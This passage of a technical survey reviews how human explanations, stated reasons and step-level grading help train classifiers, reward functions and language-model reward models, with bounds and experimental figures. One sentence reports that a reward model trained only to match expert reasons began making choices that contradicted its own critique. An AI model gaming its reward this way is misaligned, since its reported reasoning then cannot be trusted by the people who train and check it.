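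In both of these analyses the teacher plans ahead. Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, study a person who only reacts to errors, in whatever order the examples happen to arrive. For each new case the learner gives a label and a *precedent*, an earlier case with that label. If the label is right, the teacher does nothing. If it is wrong, the teacher supplies the right label and a feature that the new case has and the precedent lacks. With zebras, horses and dolphins, their algorithm might run like this:

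1. The learner starts with one labelled animal, a zebra, and adopts "zebra" as its default answer.
2. It sees a horse. It has no rules yet, so it answers "zebra" and points to the first animal. The teacher replies that this is a horse, because it has no stripes. The learner stores the rule "no stripes: horse" together with this horse.
3. It sees a dolphin, which has no stripes, so it answers "horse" and points to the stored horse. The teacher replies that this is a dolphin, because it lives in water. The learner narrows its rule to "no stripes and not in water: horse".
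4. It sees another dolphin. The horse rule no longer applies, so it falls back on "zebra". The teacher again replies that this is a dolphin, because it lives in water, and the learner stores "lives in water: dolphin".

After three mistakes, the learner classifies all three animals correctly. The features only have to separate classes, not define them. "Lives in water" is enough to separate this group of animals from horses, even though many mammals live in water.

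The analysis assumes that all cases fall into m groups, or *components*. Every case in a component has the same label, and for any two components with different labels there is a single feature that all members of one have and all members of the other lack. The learner doesn't know the components. Under this assumption it makes at most m² mistakes, however many features exist. The proof is a count of the features in the learner's rules:

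- Every mistake adds exactly one feature to the rules, either by starting a rule or by narrowing one.
- The learner never has more than one rule per component, because a rule always continues to cover the whole component it started from. That makes at most m rules.
- Each time a rule is narrowed, it permanently excludes at least one other component, so no rule has more than m features.

With m = 20 components, the limit is m² = 400 mistakes. If the teacher reuses the same few features, the limit falls to m times the number of different features. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) later proved in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* that no algorithm can improve on the order of m² in the worst case.

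Any decision tree with m leaves fits the assumption, because its leaves serve as the components and the feature at the fork between two leaves separates them. A variant of the algorithm learns rules that consist of m alternatives, each a list of c conditions, and makes at most m(c + 1) mistakes. Learning such rules from labels is computationally intractable in the standard setting. The variant therefore has an advantage in computing time, but this doesn't by itself imply that a person would have to supply more labels to teach the same rules.

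Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate the method on a table of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven classes. In the run they report, the learner started from a frog and made 14 mistakes before it classified every animal correctly. It classified a sea snake as a fish based on a herring, and the simulated teacher answered that the sea snake has no fins. Later it classified the sea snake as an amphibian based on the frog, and the teacher answered that the sea snake has a tail. The teacher chose at random among the features that distinguished the two animals, so a person might have done better.

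The run took 29 annotations (15 labels, including the frog's, and 14 features), while labelling the whole table takes 101. But the teacher also has to check the correct predictions, which takes much the same knowledge as labelling the animals, and a bound on mistakes doesn't count this work. The experiment also had no run with labels alone, so it doesn't show how many mistakes the features prevented.

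A reviewer for NIPS 2018, where the paper appeared, complained that the method seems to shift the whole effort of producing the model to the user. The zoo run partly supports this complaint, since each of the 14 conditions in the final list of rules is a feature the teacher named or the opposite of one. The algorithm arranges the conditions and finds the cases that require another one.

### From no saving to an unlimited one

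The m² bound covers one kind of teacher, and *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* extends the theory to any class of teachers, where a teacher is a labelling rule combined with a rule for choosing which feature to name. The paper defines a number for each class, the *DFF dimension*, by imagining an opponent who picks the examples and makes the learner's every prediction wrong.

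The opponent's plan is a tree. At each node the opponent presents an example, and the node has one branch for each answer the learner could give, where an answer is an available precedent with its label. On each branch, the opponent declares the answer wrong, names a feature and presents the next example. Every path through the tree must be consistent with at least one teacher in the class. The DFF dimension is the number of rounds in the longest such plan, and the best deterministic learner makes exactly that many mistakes in the worst case. In each round, this learner chooses the answer that will leave the smallest dimension if it is wrong.

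The corresponding number for labels alone is the *Littlestone dimension*. Its tree needs only two branches at each node, because the learner's answer doesn't affect what the opponent reveals. With feature feedback, the choice of precedent determines which feature the learner hears about, so a good choice can give the learner more information.

For a class described by R rules with up to M conditions each, and a default label for everything else, the DFF dimension is at most R × M, and in some cases exactly R × M. Ten rules with five conditions each therefore take at most 50 corrections, however many features the learner has to consider. Each correction consists of a label and a feature, so this is at most 100 annotations.

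For a single rule, the bound can be compared with the fewest labels an ideal teacher would need. *Mixed Initiative Active Learning* gives this number, called the teaching dimension, as the smaller of r + 2 and n + 1 for a rule with r conditions among n features. The teacher shows two positive examples that agree only on the relevant features, then r negative examples that each violate one condition. A rule with five conditions takes seven labels this way, compared with up to five corrections, or ten annotations, in discriminative feature feedback. Naming features saves nothing over a teacher who can build the ideal examples, but the person doesn't have to build any and can deal with errors as they occur.

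*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* also proves that the gap in mistakes between learning with feature feedback and learning from labels alone can be infinite. Its example is the one-feature class with infinitely many features. The learner starts with two labelled cases, one with no features and the label "no", and one with every feature and the label "yes". It answers "no" to each new case, pointing to the case without features, until it is wrong. The teacher then names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the one without features. In this class that feature is the rule, so the learner makes no more mistakes.

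If the learner receives only labels, an opponent can make it wrong in every round. Each round, the opponent presents a case that has infinitely many of the remaining candidate features and lacks infinitely many others. Whichever label the learner predicts, the opponent declares the other one correct, and infinitely many candidates remain.

This is about the most favourable example possible, because the first correction reveals the rule. The gap also depends on the opponent choosing the examples. If a helpful teacher chose them, it could present the case that has only the right feature, and one label would be enough. At the other extreme, the paper turns any labels-only problem into one with feature feedback by letting the teacher name the feature "is this particular case", which is true but useless, so the number of mistakes stays the same.

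The number of corrections a learner needs also depends on how much information each correction of the output gives. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) considers a learner that has to find the right sequence of L steps. With only a score, the learner may have to try every possible sequence. If the feedback locates the first mistake, the learner can search one step at a time, and if it also corrects that mistake, the difficulty grows only in proportion to L. If the feedback gives the whole answer, one try is enough. In this setting, concept feedback therefore helps more than a score but less than the full answer.

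### Teachers who make mistakes

These results assume that the teacher never makes mistakes. Dasgupta and Sabato allow *exceptions*, cases where the feedback doesn't fit the components. An exception may be a human error or an animal, like the platypus, that breaks simple rules.

Replacing exceptions with extra components can make the guarantee on the number of mistakes worthless. Suppose every animal except the platypus belongs to one component. If exceptions aren't allowed, the platypus needs its own component, and a single feature must separate it from each of the other animals. Those animals then have to be divided into those that differ from the platypus in the first feature, those that differ in the second, and so on. One component can turn into more components than there are features, and the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of components.

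Dasgupta and Sabato designed an algorithm that tolerates exceptions directly, and Sabato (2022), in *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback*, found a simpler one with a better guarantee. It deletes any rule that reaches m conditions, because a rule based on correct feedback never gets that long. With e exceptions, it makes at most

m(m − 1) + m·e

mistakes. For ten components this is 90 plus ten for every exception. If each component has its own label, a different algorithm makes at most 2m(m − 1) + 6e mistakes on average, so an exception costs about six mistakes regardless of the number of components.

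When examples arrive at random and a fixed share of them are exceptions, the improvement is larger. Dasgupta and Sabato could guarantee only that the error rate approaches m² times the share of exceptions, where m is the number of components. With ten components and 1% exceptions, that bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing, whereas the error rate of Sabato's algorithm approaches 1%.

For teacher classes in general, a simple remedy is to restart the learner whenever it has made more mistakes than a perfect teacher would have allowed. Let D be the DFF dimension. A run with D + 1 mistakes must contain at least one exception, so e exceptions can cause at most e restarts. The total is therefore at most

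(e + 1)D + e

With D = 10, the limit rises from 10 mistakes with a perfect teacher to 120 with ten exceptions. When the learner receives only labels, the best limit is e plus a constant multiple of (√(e·D) + D), where e is the number of wrong labels and D is now the Littlestone dimension. Once there are many wrong labels, each additional one raises this limit by little more than one mistake.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* proves that, for some classes, no algorithm can do much better than the restarts. The proof uses *secret sharing*, a cryptographic method that splits a secret into parts so that D of them together reveal it but D − 1 reveal nothing. In the class constructed for the proof, each named feature is one part of a description of the right rule, and parts combine only if the learner received them for the same precedent. The opponent gives e examples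 the wrong label. When the learner uses one of these as a precedent, the features it receives are useless, but it can't discover this until it has made D mistakes with that precedent.

Therefore, no general *no-regret* algorithm exists. Regret is the number of mistakes beyond e, and a no-regret algorithm's regret per round shrinks towards zero over time. In the constructed class, with D at least 3, the opponent can keep regret per round above a fixed positive level by making a small share of the rounds exceptions.

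No-regret algorithms exist for some classes. The component model lies between these and the worst case, with a penalty of up to m per exception, while D is of the order of m². Few people would hand out explanations like shares of a cryptographic secret, but the mechanism behind the proof could plausibly operate outside it. Each explanation in this protocol compares a new case with an old one, so a wrong label in the learner's memory can spoil later explanations even if they are correct.

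### Explanations that narrow the choice of models

Attribution penalties need a different kind of theorem, because the person there constrains a model's explanations on a sample of inputs and the model learns from ordinary labels at the same time. Pukdee, Sam and colleagues (2023), in *Learning with Explanation Constraints*, treat the feedback as a way to shrink the set of models that training can choose from. Let H be the full set and H_τ the models whose explanations violate the constraint by at most τ on average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model h that fits n labelled examples best within the constraint satisfies, roughly,

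err(h) ≤ err(best model in H_τ) + 2Rₙ(H_τ) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

Here err is the error rate on new cases, and Rₙ is the *Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on n examples. The exact statement loosens τ slightly, by an amount that shrinks as people annotate more explanations. Without the constraint, H replaces H_τ. The constraint helps if it excludes models that could have fitted noise, which lowers the second term, but it hurts if it excludes the models that predict well, which raises the first term.

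A linear model's input gradient is its list of weights, so a person can constrain it by saying which direction the weights should point. Pukdee and colleagues calculate the effect for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With 1,000 inputs and a tolerance of 0.1 radians (about six degrees), the constraint reduces the second term in their formula to about a tenth of its unconstrained value. Since this term falls with the square root of n, reaching the same value without the constraint would take about 100 times as many labels. The third term doesn't change, so the overall saving is smaller.

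However, two linear classifiers whose weights differ by six degrees agree on about 97% of such inputs, so anyone who could state the direction that precisely would already have a good classifier. A mask contains much less information. If it rules out 90% of the inputs, a similar calculation reduces the second term to about 32% of its original value, the same reduction as from ten times as many labels.

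The result for networks with one hidden layer is weaker. The constraint improves on the usual bound only if the tolerance is below 2B/(3m), where m is the number of hidden units and B limits their total output weight. A wider network's gradients therefore have to be closer to the ones the person specified.

In their experiments, constraints helped mainly when labels were scarce. On text data sets from YouTube and Yelp, the explanations came from simple rules of thumb, such as that "delicious" suggests a positive review. Their method outperformed the alternatives in most settings, though it also used 500 unlabelled texts. An expert writes each rule once and the software applies it to every text, so training on more explanations takes little extra human effort.

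The theorem covers only new cases from the same source as the training data, which limits what it can explain about shortcuts. As long as the hospital tag predicts the disease, the most accurate models use it. A constraint against using the tag excludes those models and raises the bound's first term. The bound is therefore compatible with the small loss of accuracy that Schramowski and colleagues saw on their original leaf images, but it doesn't cover the gain in accuracy that people hope for at another hospital.

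### When a bottleneck saves annotations

Koh and colleagues based their advice about when concept bottlenecks help on a proof for a linear model. An input consists of d independent, normally distributed numbers. The k concepts are weighted sums of these numbers plus noise with variance σ_C², and the answer is a weighted sum of the concepts plus noise with variance σ_Y². The proof compares an independent bottleneck with an ordinary model. As the number of training examples grows, the ratio of their excess errors satisfies

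excess error of bottleneck / excess error of ordinary model ≤ ((k/d)·σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

The excess error is the part of the error that more training data could remove. An ordinary model has to estimate d weights from answers affected by both kinds of noise, so its excess error is about d(σ_Y² + σ_C²)/n for n examples. The bottleneck model estimates only k weights from the noisy answers. It also has to estimate d weights for the concepts, but only the concept noise affects those estimates, so its excess error is at most about (k·σ_Y² + d·σ_C²)/n.

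If k/d = 0.01, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most (0.01 + 0.1)/1.1 = 0.1, so the bottleneck needs at most a tenth of the examples. But with ten concepts, each example needs 11 annotations instead of one, so a tenth of the examples takes 1.1 times as many annotations as the ordinary model. Strictly, the theorem requires more, because its proof fits the two parts of the bottleneck on separate data sets of equal size. Each example needs ten concept values in the first set, and ten concept values and an answer in the second, which brings the total to 2.1 times that of the ordinary model.

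With cleaner concepts (σ_C² = 0.01), the ratio falls to about 0.02. Each example takes 11 annotations, so the bottleneck needs only 22% as many annotations as the ordinary model. Even with perfectly clean concepts, the ratio is k/d, so a bottleneck saves annotations only if k(k + 1) is less than d. With 1,000 inputs, that allows at most 31 concepts. Reusing existing annotations, or filling in concept values from a table, would allow more.

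### Assumptions that real models break

The bottleneck calculation assumes that the concepts contain everything the input reveals about the answer. When they don't, the model can lower its training loss by encoding the missing information in the concept values, as in the knee example with only one named sign of arthritis. The formula doesn't account for this leakage, or for corrections that make the answer worse.

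Discriminative feature feedback assumes that the learner can already detect whether a case has the feature the teacher names. In the table of animals, someone had recorded all 21 features in advance. Before an image network can use the correction "no stripes", it needs a reliable stripe detector, and training one may take many labelled images. Dasgupta and colleagues expected neural networks to supply such features increasingly well, though training those networks would still take work.

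The learner's explanations are also faithful by construction, because the precedent it shows is the one attached to the rule it applied. The teacher's objection therefore identifies the faulty rule. A neural network has no such list of rules. Software can display the most similar training image next to a prediction, but the prediction may not depend on that image. If it doesn't, objecting to the comparison won't correct the network.

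The teacher has to name a feature that separates two whole components without having seen most of their members. But people compare the two cases in front of them. Someone might distinguish a brown horse from a zebra by its colour, which works for this pair but fails for a white horse. The learner would build a rule on brownness, and this answer would count as an exception under the theorems.

Finally, the learners in the mistake bounds immediately and permanently discard every rule that contradicts the feedback. Gradient descent changes a network's weights only slightly at each step, and a penalty reduces the network's reliance on a feature without ruling it out. By the reasoning for the one-feature class, a single statement that the corners don't matter should be enough for the "colors" task, but Ross and colleagues' network needed 50 marked images, repeated in every training step.

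## Asking people which features matter to their preferences

The learners in the proofs above looked for a rule that gives each case its right label, but many tasks have no right label. How closely a car should pass another, for example, depends partly on what its passenger likes. In such cases, engineers often show a person two behaviours and ask which is better. They fit a *reward function*, which gives better behaviours higher scores, to many such choices, and then train the robot or language model to score well.

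Most methods assume that the person chooses behaviour A over B with probability

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

where R is the reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In the simplest version, R is a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance to other cars, so learning the reward means finding the weights. The choice between A and B is output feedback. A person gives concept feedback by also saying which features mattered.

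### What one comparison leaves open

Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. Let size be 1 for large and 0 for small, and colour 1 for red and 0 for blue. The learner can then conclude only that

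θ_size + θ_colour > 0

where θ is a feature's weight. Someone who cares only about size would choose this way, and so would someone who cares only about redness. More pairs of the same kind just repeat the inequality.

If the person adds that size was the reason, the learner can infer that they would also prefer a large blue box to a small red one:

θ_size − θ_colour > 0

Together, the two inequalities mean that θ_size is greater than the absolute value of θ_colour, so size determines the preference whenever the two features conflict. But the person could also have provided the second inequality by comparing a large blue box with a small red one. In this example, naming the feature saves one comparison, or provides the same information when no such pair is available.

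With more features, it is harder to know which extra pair to show. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, assume that any feature a person doesn't mention is irrelevant to the choice. Their program swaps the values of the unmentioned features between the two options, in every combination, and keeps the person's choice as the label. If two mushrooms differ in six features and the person names one, this produces 2⁵ − 1 = 31 new comparisons, or 32 with the original. If the person's preference is a weighted sum of the features, the comparison in which every unmentioned feature counts against the chosen mushroom implies all the others. But picking that pair in advance would require knowing the direction of each preference.

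The swaps produce wrong labels if the person leaves out a feature that matters to them. Suppose colour contributes 5 points to the preferred mushroom's lead, shape and weight contribute 3 each, and the person mentions only colour. After the program swaps shape and weight, the lead is 5 − 3 − 3 = −1, but the program still labels this mushroom as better.

### Driving styles and mushrooms

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car how to drive, using a reward with seven features. After each choice between two trajectories, the program asked which feature was most responsible for the preference. It assumed that the probability of naming feature f is proportional to

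exp(β · θ_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)|)

Here Φ_f is the feature's total along a trajectory, and a larger β means more reliable answers. People are therefore most likely to name a feature that has a large weight and differs a lot between the trajectories. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the weights and chooses the next pair of trajectories so that the answer will rule out as many candidate weights as possible.

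Ten students with driving experience answered 20 queries that asked which option they preferred and which features mattered to that choice, and 20 that asked only for the preference. The program learned a reward function from each set, and the students then compared the resulting trajectories in ten new situations. They chose the trajectory produced with the feature questions 74% of the time. Both methods used 20 queries, but a query with both questions asks for two annotations. With equal annotations, the preference-only method would have had up to 40 choices to learn from. The study didn't compare how long the two kinds of query took to answer.

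Some of the gain may also have come from easier pairs. In a pilot study, students chose between trajectories more reliably when they also answered feature questions, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. At a reward difference of 0.5, that means choosing the better trajectory 94% of the time instead of 69%. Basu and colleagues point out that their program selects pairs that differ in only a few features when the comparison includes a feature question. A baseline with equally simple pairs might have narrowed the gap without any feature questions.

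Peng and colleagues measured time in a study of 36 people recruited online. They divided the people into three groups of 12 and asked each person about 30 pairs of mushrooms. The first group chose the better mushroom in each pair. The second also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and the third did both and also said which features mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate reward model, especially when only a few of the six features affected the reward.

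The third group made up to seven choices and wrote a description for each pair, while the first group made one choice. The third group still didn't take significantly longer than the first (p = 0.41), although the second group did (p = 0.03). This is odd because the third group had to do everything the second did and also write a description. With 12 people per group, a few fast or slow workers can hide a real difference, so the result is weak evidence that the descriptions took no extra time.

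The task also made it unusually easy for participants to give reasons. They received a reward function and learned to calculate each mushroom's score from it, so by the time they chose, they had already looked up the points for every feature, which someone choosing by taste can't do.

In a second task, booking flights, Peng and colleagues used descriptions that people had written for an earlier study, such as wanting the fewest stops. They used GPT-4 to identify which of eight features each description mentioned. The choices were simulated, and the method again needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices alone, so it can work even when some reasons are loosely worded.

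### Teaching a feature that the robot lacks

A person can name a feature only if the robot already computes it. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that carries a cup over a laptop and has no feature for distance from the laptop. When a person pushes the arm away, the robot estimates how well its existing features explain the push. If they explain it poorly, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the robot's hand above the laptop and moves it away until the distance seems safe. The person then repeats this from other heights and in other directions.

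The feature should decrease along each trace, so every earlier position ranks above every later one. In the experiments with an expert, traces averaged 39 positions. A trace of that length gives 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 ordered pairs, so ten give 7,410. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the Bradley–Terry formula, and the robot then uses the original push to adjust the feature's weight.

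Twelve people, all with a technical background, taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features had errors much closer to those of an expert's features than to those of random features. Bobu and colleagues then built reward functions from the users' features and compared them with reward functions inferred entirely from ten demonstrations of the task. The ones built from users' features were closer to the true reward, even though experts had given the demonstrations on a physical robot. But experts also gave the corrections that set the weights of the users' features.

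The study compared traces with demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether traces take less effort than choosing between two behaviours. It also counted the traces and demonstrations but didn't measure how long they took. A follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), extends the method to robots that start without the relevant features. The person teaches each feature separately and then the combined reward. At ten traces per feature, five features would take 50 traces before the person could begin teaching the robot how to balance them.

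### Reasons in plain language

Hwang and colleagues avoid a fixed list of features by attaching a sentence to each choice, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the sentence into a direction ψ, and the program splits its representation φ of a trajectory into a part along ψ and a remainder:

φ∥ = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

Training requires the reward from φ∥ to explain the choice and the reward from φ⊥ to be about equal for the two trajectories. If colour lies in φ⊥, it can no longer explain why the person chose the larger cube.

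In their simulation, a robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. These are the shares of test pairs in which the learned reward ranked the right trajectory higher, averaged over the same two tasks for each kind of input:

| Input | Tasks in training | Choices only | Choices and reasons |
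|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical readings | 2 | 71% | 88% |
| Numerical readings | 4 | 77% | 83% |
| Images | 2 | 42% | 85% |
| Images | 4 | 70% | 98% |

With images and two tasks, choices alone gave a below-chance result, as one would expect from a reward that follows colour. Training on two further tasks reduced the advantage of reasons from 17 to about five points for numerical readings, but for images the advantage stayed at 28 points. More varied comparisons can therefore partly replace reasons. The experiment did not test the most direct alternative, a baseline with a few colour-swapped pairs from the same task.

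Giving reasons for only some of the choices kept most of the gain in accuracy. On the task of picking up the cube, with numerical readings, accuracy was 82.0% when all choices had reasons and 78.3% when a quarter of them did, compared with 54.0% for a model trained on that task without reasons. A quarter of the 1,000 choices per task is 250 reasons, but the program attached the same sentence to all of them, so a person could have stated it once for the whole data set. The experiment measures how useful a correct reason is, and it involved no human effort.

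### Written reasons for language models

Developers also train language models on choices between two replies. A common method, direct preference optimization, raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added a second task, in which the model learns to write a reason for the preference. On one data set, a model trained with reasons on 3,000 pairs beat the starting model in about 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o. Training without reasons needed about 9,000 pairs to reach the same rate.

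Language models wrote the reasons; Just and colleagues considered human reasons too costly to collect. In the main experiments, the model that wrote the reasons was also the one they trained. The result therefore shows that explanations can make training more efficient, but not that human reasons do. If people had written the reasons, they would have made 3,000 choices and written 3,000 reasons, instead of making 9,000 choices. That would have saved time only if writing a reason took less than twice as long as making a choice.

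Experts compared pairs of replies and explained their choices for a dataset called HelpSteer3. Two groups of researchers used it to train reward models that write a critique before choosing a reply. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, argue that the choice alone is a poor training signal because a model that guesses between two replies is right half the time. They found that even strong models wrote flawed critiques for 20% to 30% of their correct choices. In training, they rewarded a correct choice more when its critique matched the expert's main points. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 61.6% to 64.8%.

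*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) split each expert's explanation into separate points, then multiplied the model's reward for matching those points by its reward for making the right choice. The average score on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. Rewarding only the match with the expert's reasons failed because the model began making choices that contradicted its own critique.

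Both gains are per comparison, and the two papers disagree about how much extra work it takes to collect reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* says that annotators' only extra work is organizing their reasons into separate points, since projects often already require them to explain their choices as a quality check. But it also lists the need for high-quality human annotations as a limit on scaling. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* calls critiques expensive and trains a second model to predict the extra credit where they are missing. Giving extra credit only to examples with human critiques worked worse than using no critiques at all. For a new data set, the fair baseline would be the additional comparisons that experts could make in the time it takes to write their reasons, which neither paper includes.

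### Choosing which concept to ask about

People can give a shorter answer than a written reason by judging one named quality, such as which reply is more truthful. In *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025) built a concept bottleneck model that predicts ten such qualities and combines them into a reward, using weights that depend on the prompt.

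The program doesn't ask for all ten judgements on every pair. It looks for the combination of pair and quality whose label should teach it most, measured by

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is uncertainty and the predictions come from different plausible versions of the model. The value is high when the versions are individually confident but disagree with each other. It is low when they all agree that the two replies are about equally truthful, since another label would then settle little.

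Choosing labels this way improved the predictions of the ten qualities faster than choosing at random, but it didn't improve the predictions of which reply was better. This is discouraging because Laguna and colleagues had calculated the preferences from the same ten qualities, so the concepts were guaranteed to be relevant. The method reduces the number of concept labels needed for a more readable model, but not the number of labels needed for a more accurate reward. GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the experiment involved no human time.

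### Do people report their reasons correctly?

All these methods face the objection that people may not know why they preferred something, or may leave out part of the reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the choices themselves have a similar problem, because people often answer without a settled preference or construct one on the spot. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from a data set, the majority judgement about harm changed for 18.6% of prompts.

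*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measures this inconsistency directly. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time, or 73.9% of the time when they had originally called one reply much better. Errors in people's stated reasons therefore add to the unreliability of their feedback on outputs.

Most of the experiments could not detect misreported reasons, because the researchers had supplied the correct answers. Bobu and colleagues told people which feature to teach, Peng and colleagues gave the mushroom participants the reward function, and Hwang and colleagues generated the reasons from known rewards. The driving study is the main exception, because the students answered from their own tastes and later judged the results. They preferred the car trained with feature questions, which suggests that the reasons they gave were at least partly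 right, although the easier pairs may also have contributed to that preference.

*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reasons for choosing one reply over another, such as "more accurate" or "more concise". The association between these reasons and agreement among annotators fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). Even a clear association wouldn't have shown that these were the real reasons behind the choices, because people can agree on a plausible justification.

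The damage from a wrong reason depends on how the software uses it. Basu and colleagues simulated people whose feature answers became increasingly random. Performance fell towards that of comparisons alone but not below it, so at worst the extra questions didn't help. They also let simulated people answer "I don't know". In one example, the program then assigned a probability of 0.8 to reward functions close to the true one, up from 0.6. To their surprise, that probability fell to 0.23 when the program accounted for possible "I don't know" answers in choosing its questions.

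Random errors tend to cancel out, but a person who never mentions weight creates the same error in every comparison where weight matters. Peng and colleagues reduce this error by swapping only the values that appear in the pair, so the program infers only that weight was irrelevant to this choice. Hwang and colleagues tested a looser version of their method, in which other features may affect the reward as long as the stated reason has a larger effect. When reasons varied and the background colour was misleading, the looser version reached 79.3% and 90.0% on two tasks, against 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict version. They acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect and suggest asking for them only where they would help most.

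Training on wrong reasons harmed language models. Just and colleagues shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to a different pair, and a model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reversed reasons won 10%. Annotators are unlikely to make errors this extreme, but the results show that carelessly collected reasons could be worse than none.

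A stated reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the choice. An annotator might prefer a reply for its friendly tone, then justify the choice by pointing to a real bug in the other reply's code. The annotator has misreported the reason for the preference but correctly identified an error. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports gains that fit this explanation, including a rise from 76.2% to 95.2% for the larger model on one set of coding questions. A passenger who misreports why they dislike a car's driving gives the learner no such independent fact.

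## Grading the steps of written reasoning

A passenger's reasons for disliking a car's driving are hard to check, but a line of algebra is right or wrong whoever reads it. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person can look for the line where it goes wrong. Suppose a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and a model has to find the numerator x. It writes:

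1. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5
2. 5x = 2(3x − 7)
3. 5x = 6x − 7
4. x = 7

The right answer is 14. Checking this solution against an answer key shows only that it is wrong, while a person who reads it can mark step 3 as the mistake. Researchers call feedback on the final answer alone *outcome supervision* and feedback on each step *process supervision*.

### How a model learns to grade

Both kinds of feedback usually serve to train a reward model, which then grades new solutions. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from solutions that each have a single label, right or wrong. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns from solutions with a label on each step, and after every step of a new solution it estimates the probability p that the step is correct. To compare whole solutions, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, multiply these probabilities:

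score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T

where T is the number of steps. If the PRM gives the four steps above 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the solution scores about 0.06. Multiplying puts long solutions at a slight disadvantage, since twenty steps at 0.98 score 0.67 and five score 0.90. Using the lowest step probability instead changed the accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Step labels usually stop at the first mistake because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, correctness can become ambiguous after that point. Step 4 above, for example, follows from step 3 but is false. Step labels therefore add nothing to the label "right" for a correct solution, and add only the position of the first mistake for a wrong one. In a ten-step solution, that position conveys up to 3.3 bits of information on top of the single bit in "wrong".

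Developers can use a reward model to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. They can also use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to write high-scoring solutions more often.

### Similar answers, sounder reasoning

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In the outcome version, a language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the software kept those that ended in the right answer, and the model trained on them, over several rounds. In the process version, the model learned to imitate solutions that people had written out in full. The researchers then added reward models to both. They measured wrong answers, and also how often human raters found a faulty step in a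 solution with the right answer:

| Training | Reward model | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | None | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Answers only | ORM picks solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Answers only | ORM trains the model and picks solutions | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Written solutions | None | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM picks solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |
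| Written solutions | PRM picks solutions | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Without a reward model, the two versions gave almost the same number of wrong answers. Outcome supervision needed far less human writing, because a final answer takes one to four tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), while a written solution takes hundreds.

The outcome version's reasoning was worse, though. In one solution, the model calculated correctly that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The raters often disagreed about what counted as a fault. When a fault counted only if both raters saw it, the rates of faulty reasoning without a reward model were 7.9% for training on answers only and 4.8% for training on written solutions. When one rater was enough, they were 31.7% and 18.0%.

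The third row is the most surprising because the system's rate of faulty reasoning was only 5.5%, even though it used no human reasoning apart from five worked examples in the prompt. The ORM had learned something close to step grading from final-answer labels alone. Its predictions after each step matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model finds it easier to recognize a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to right answers.

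To train the PRM, annotators read 1,560 solutions and marked the first major mistake in each. Software turned these marks into 9,856 step labels. Compared with the ORM, the PRM reduced wrong answers by 0.7 points and faulty reasoning by 0.9 points. Both differences are well within the disagreement between raters, so this experiment supports showing a model good reasoning more than it supports paying people to grade steps.

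### 800,000 labels on harder problems

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected many more step labels and used a harder problem set, MATH. Their labellers rated steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team trained the ORM on roughly ten times as many solutions, which software had graded against the answer key.

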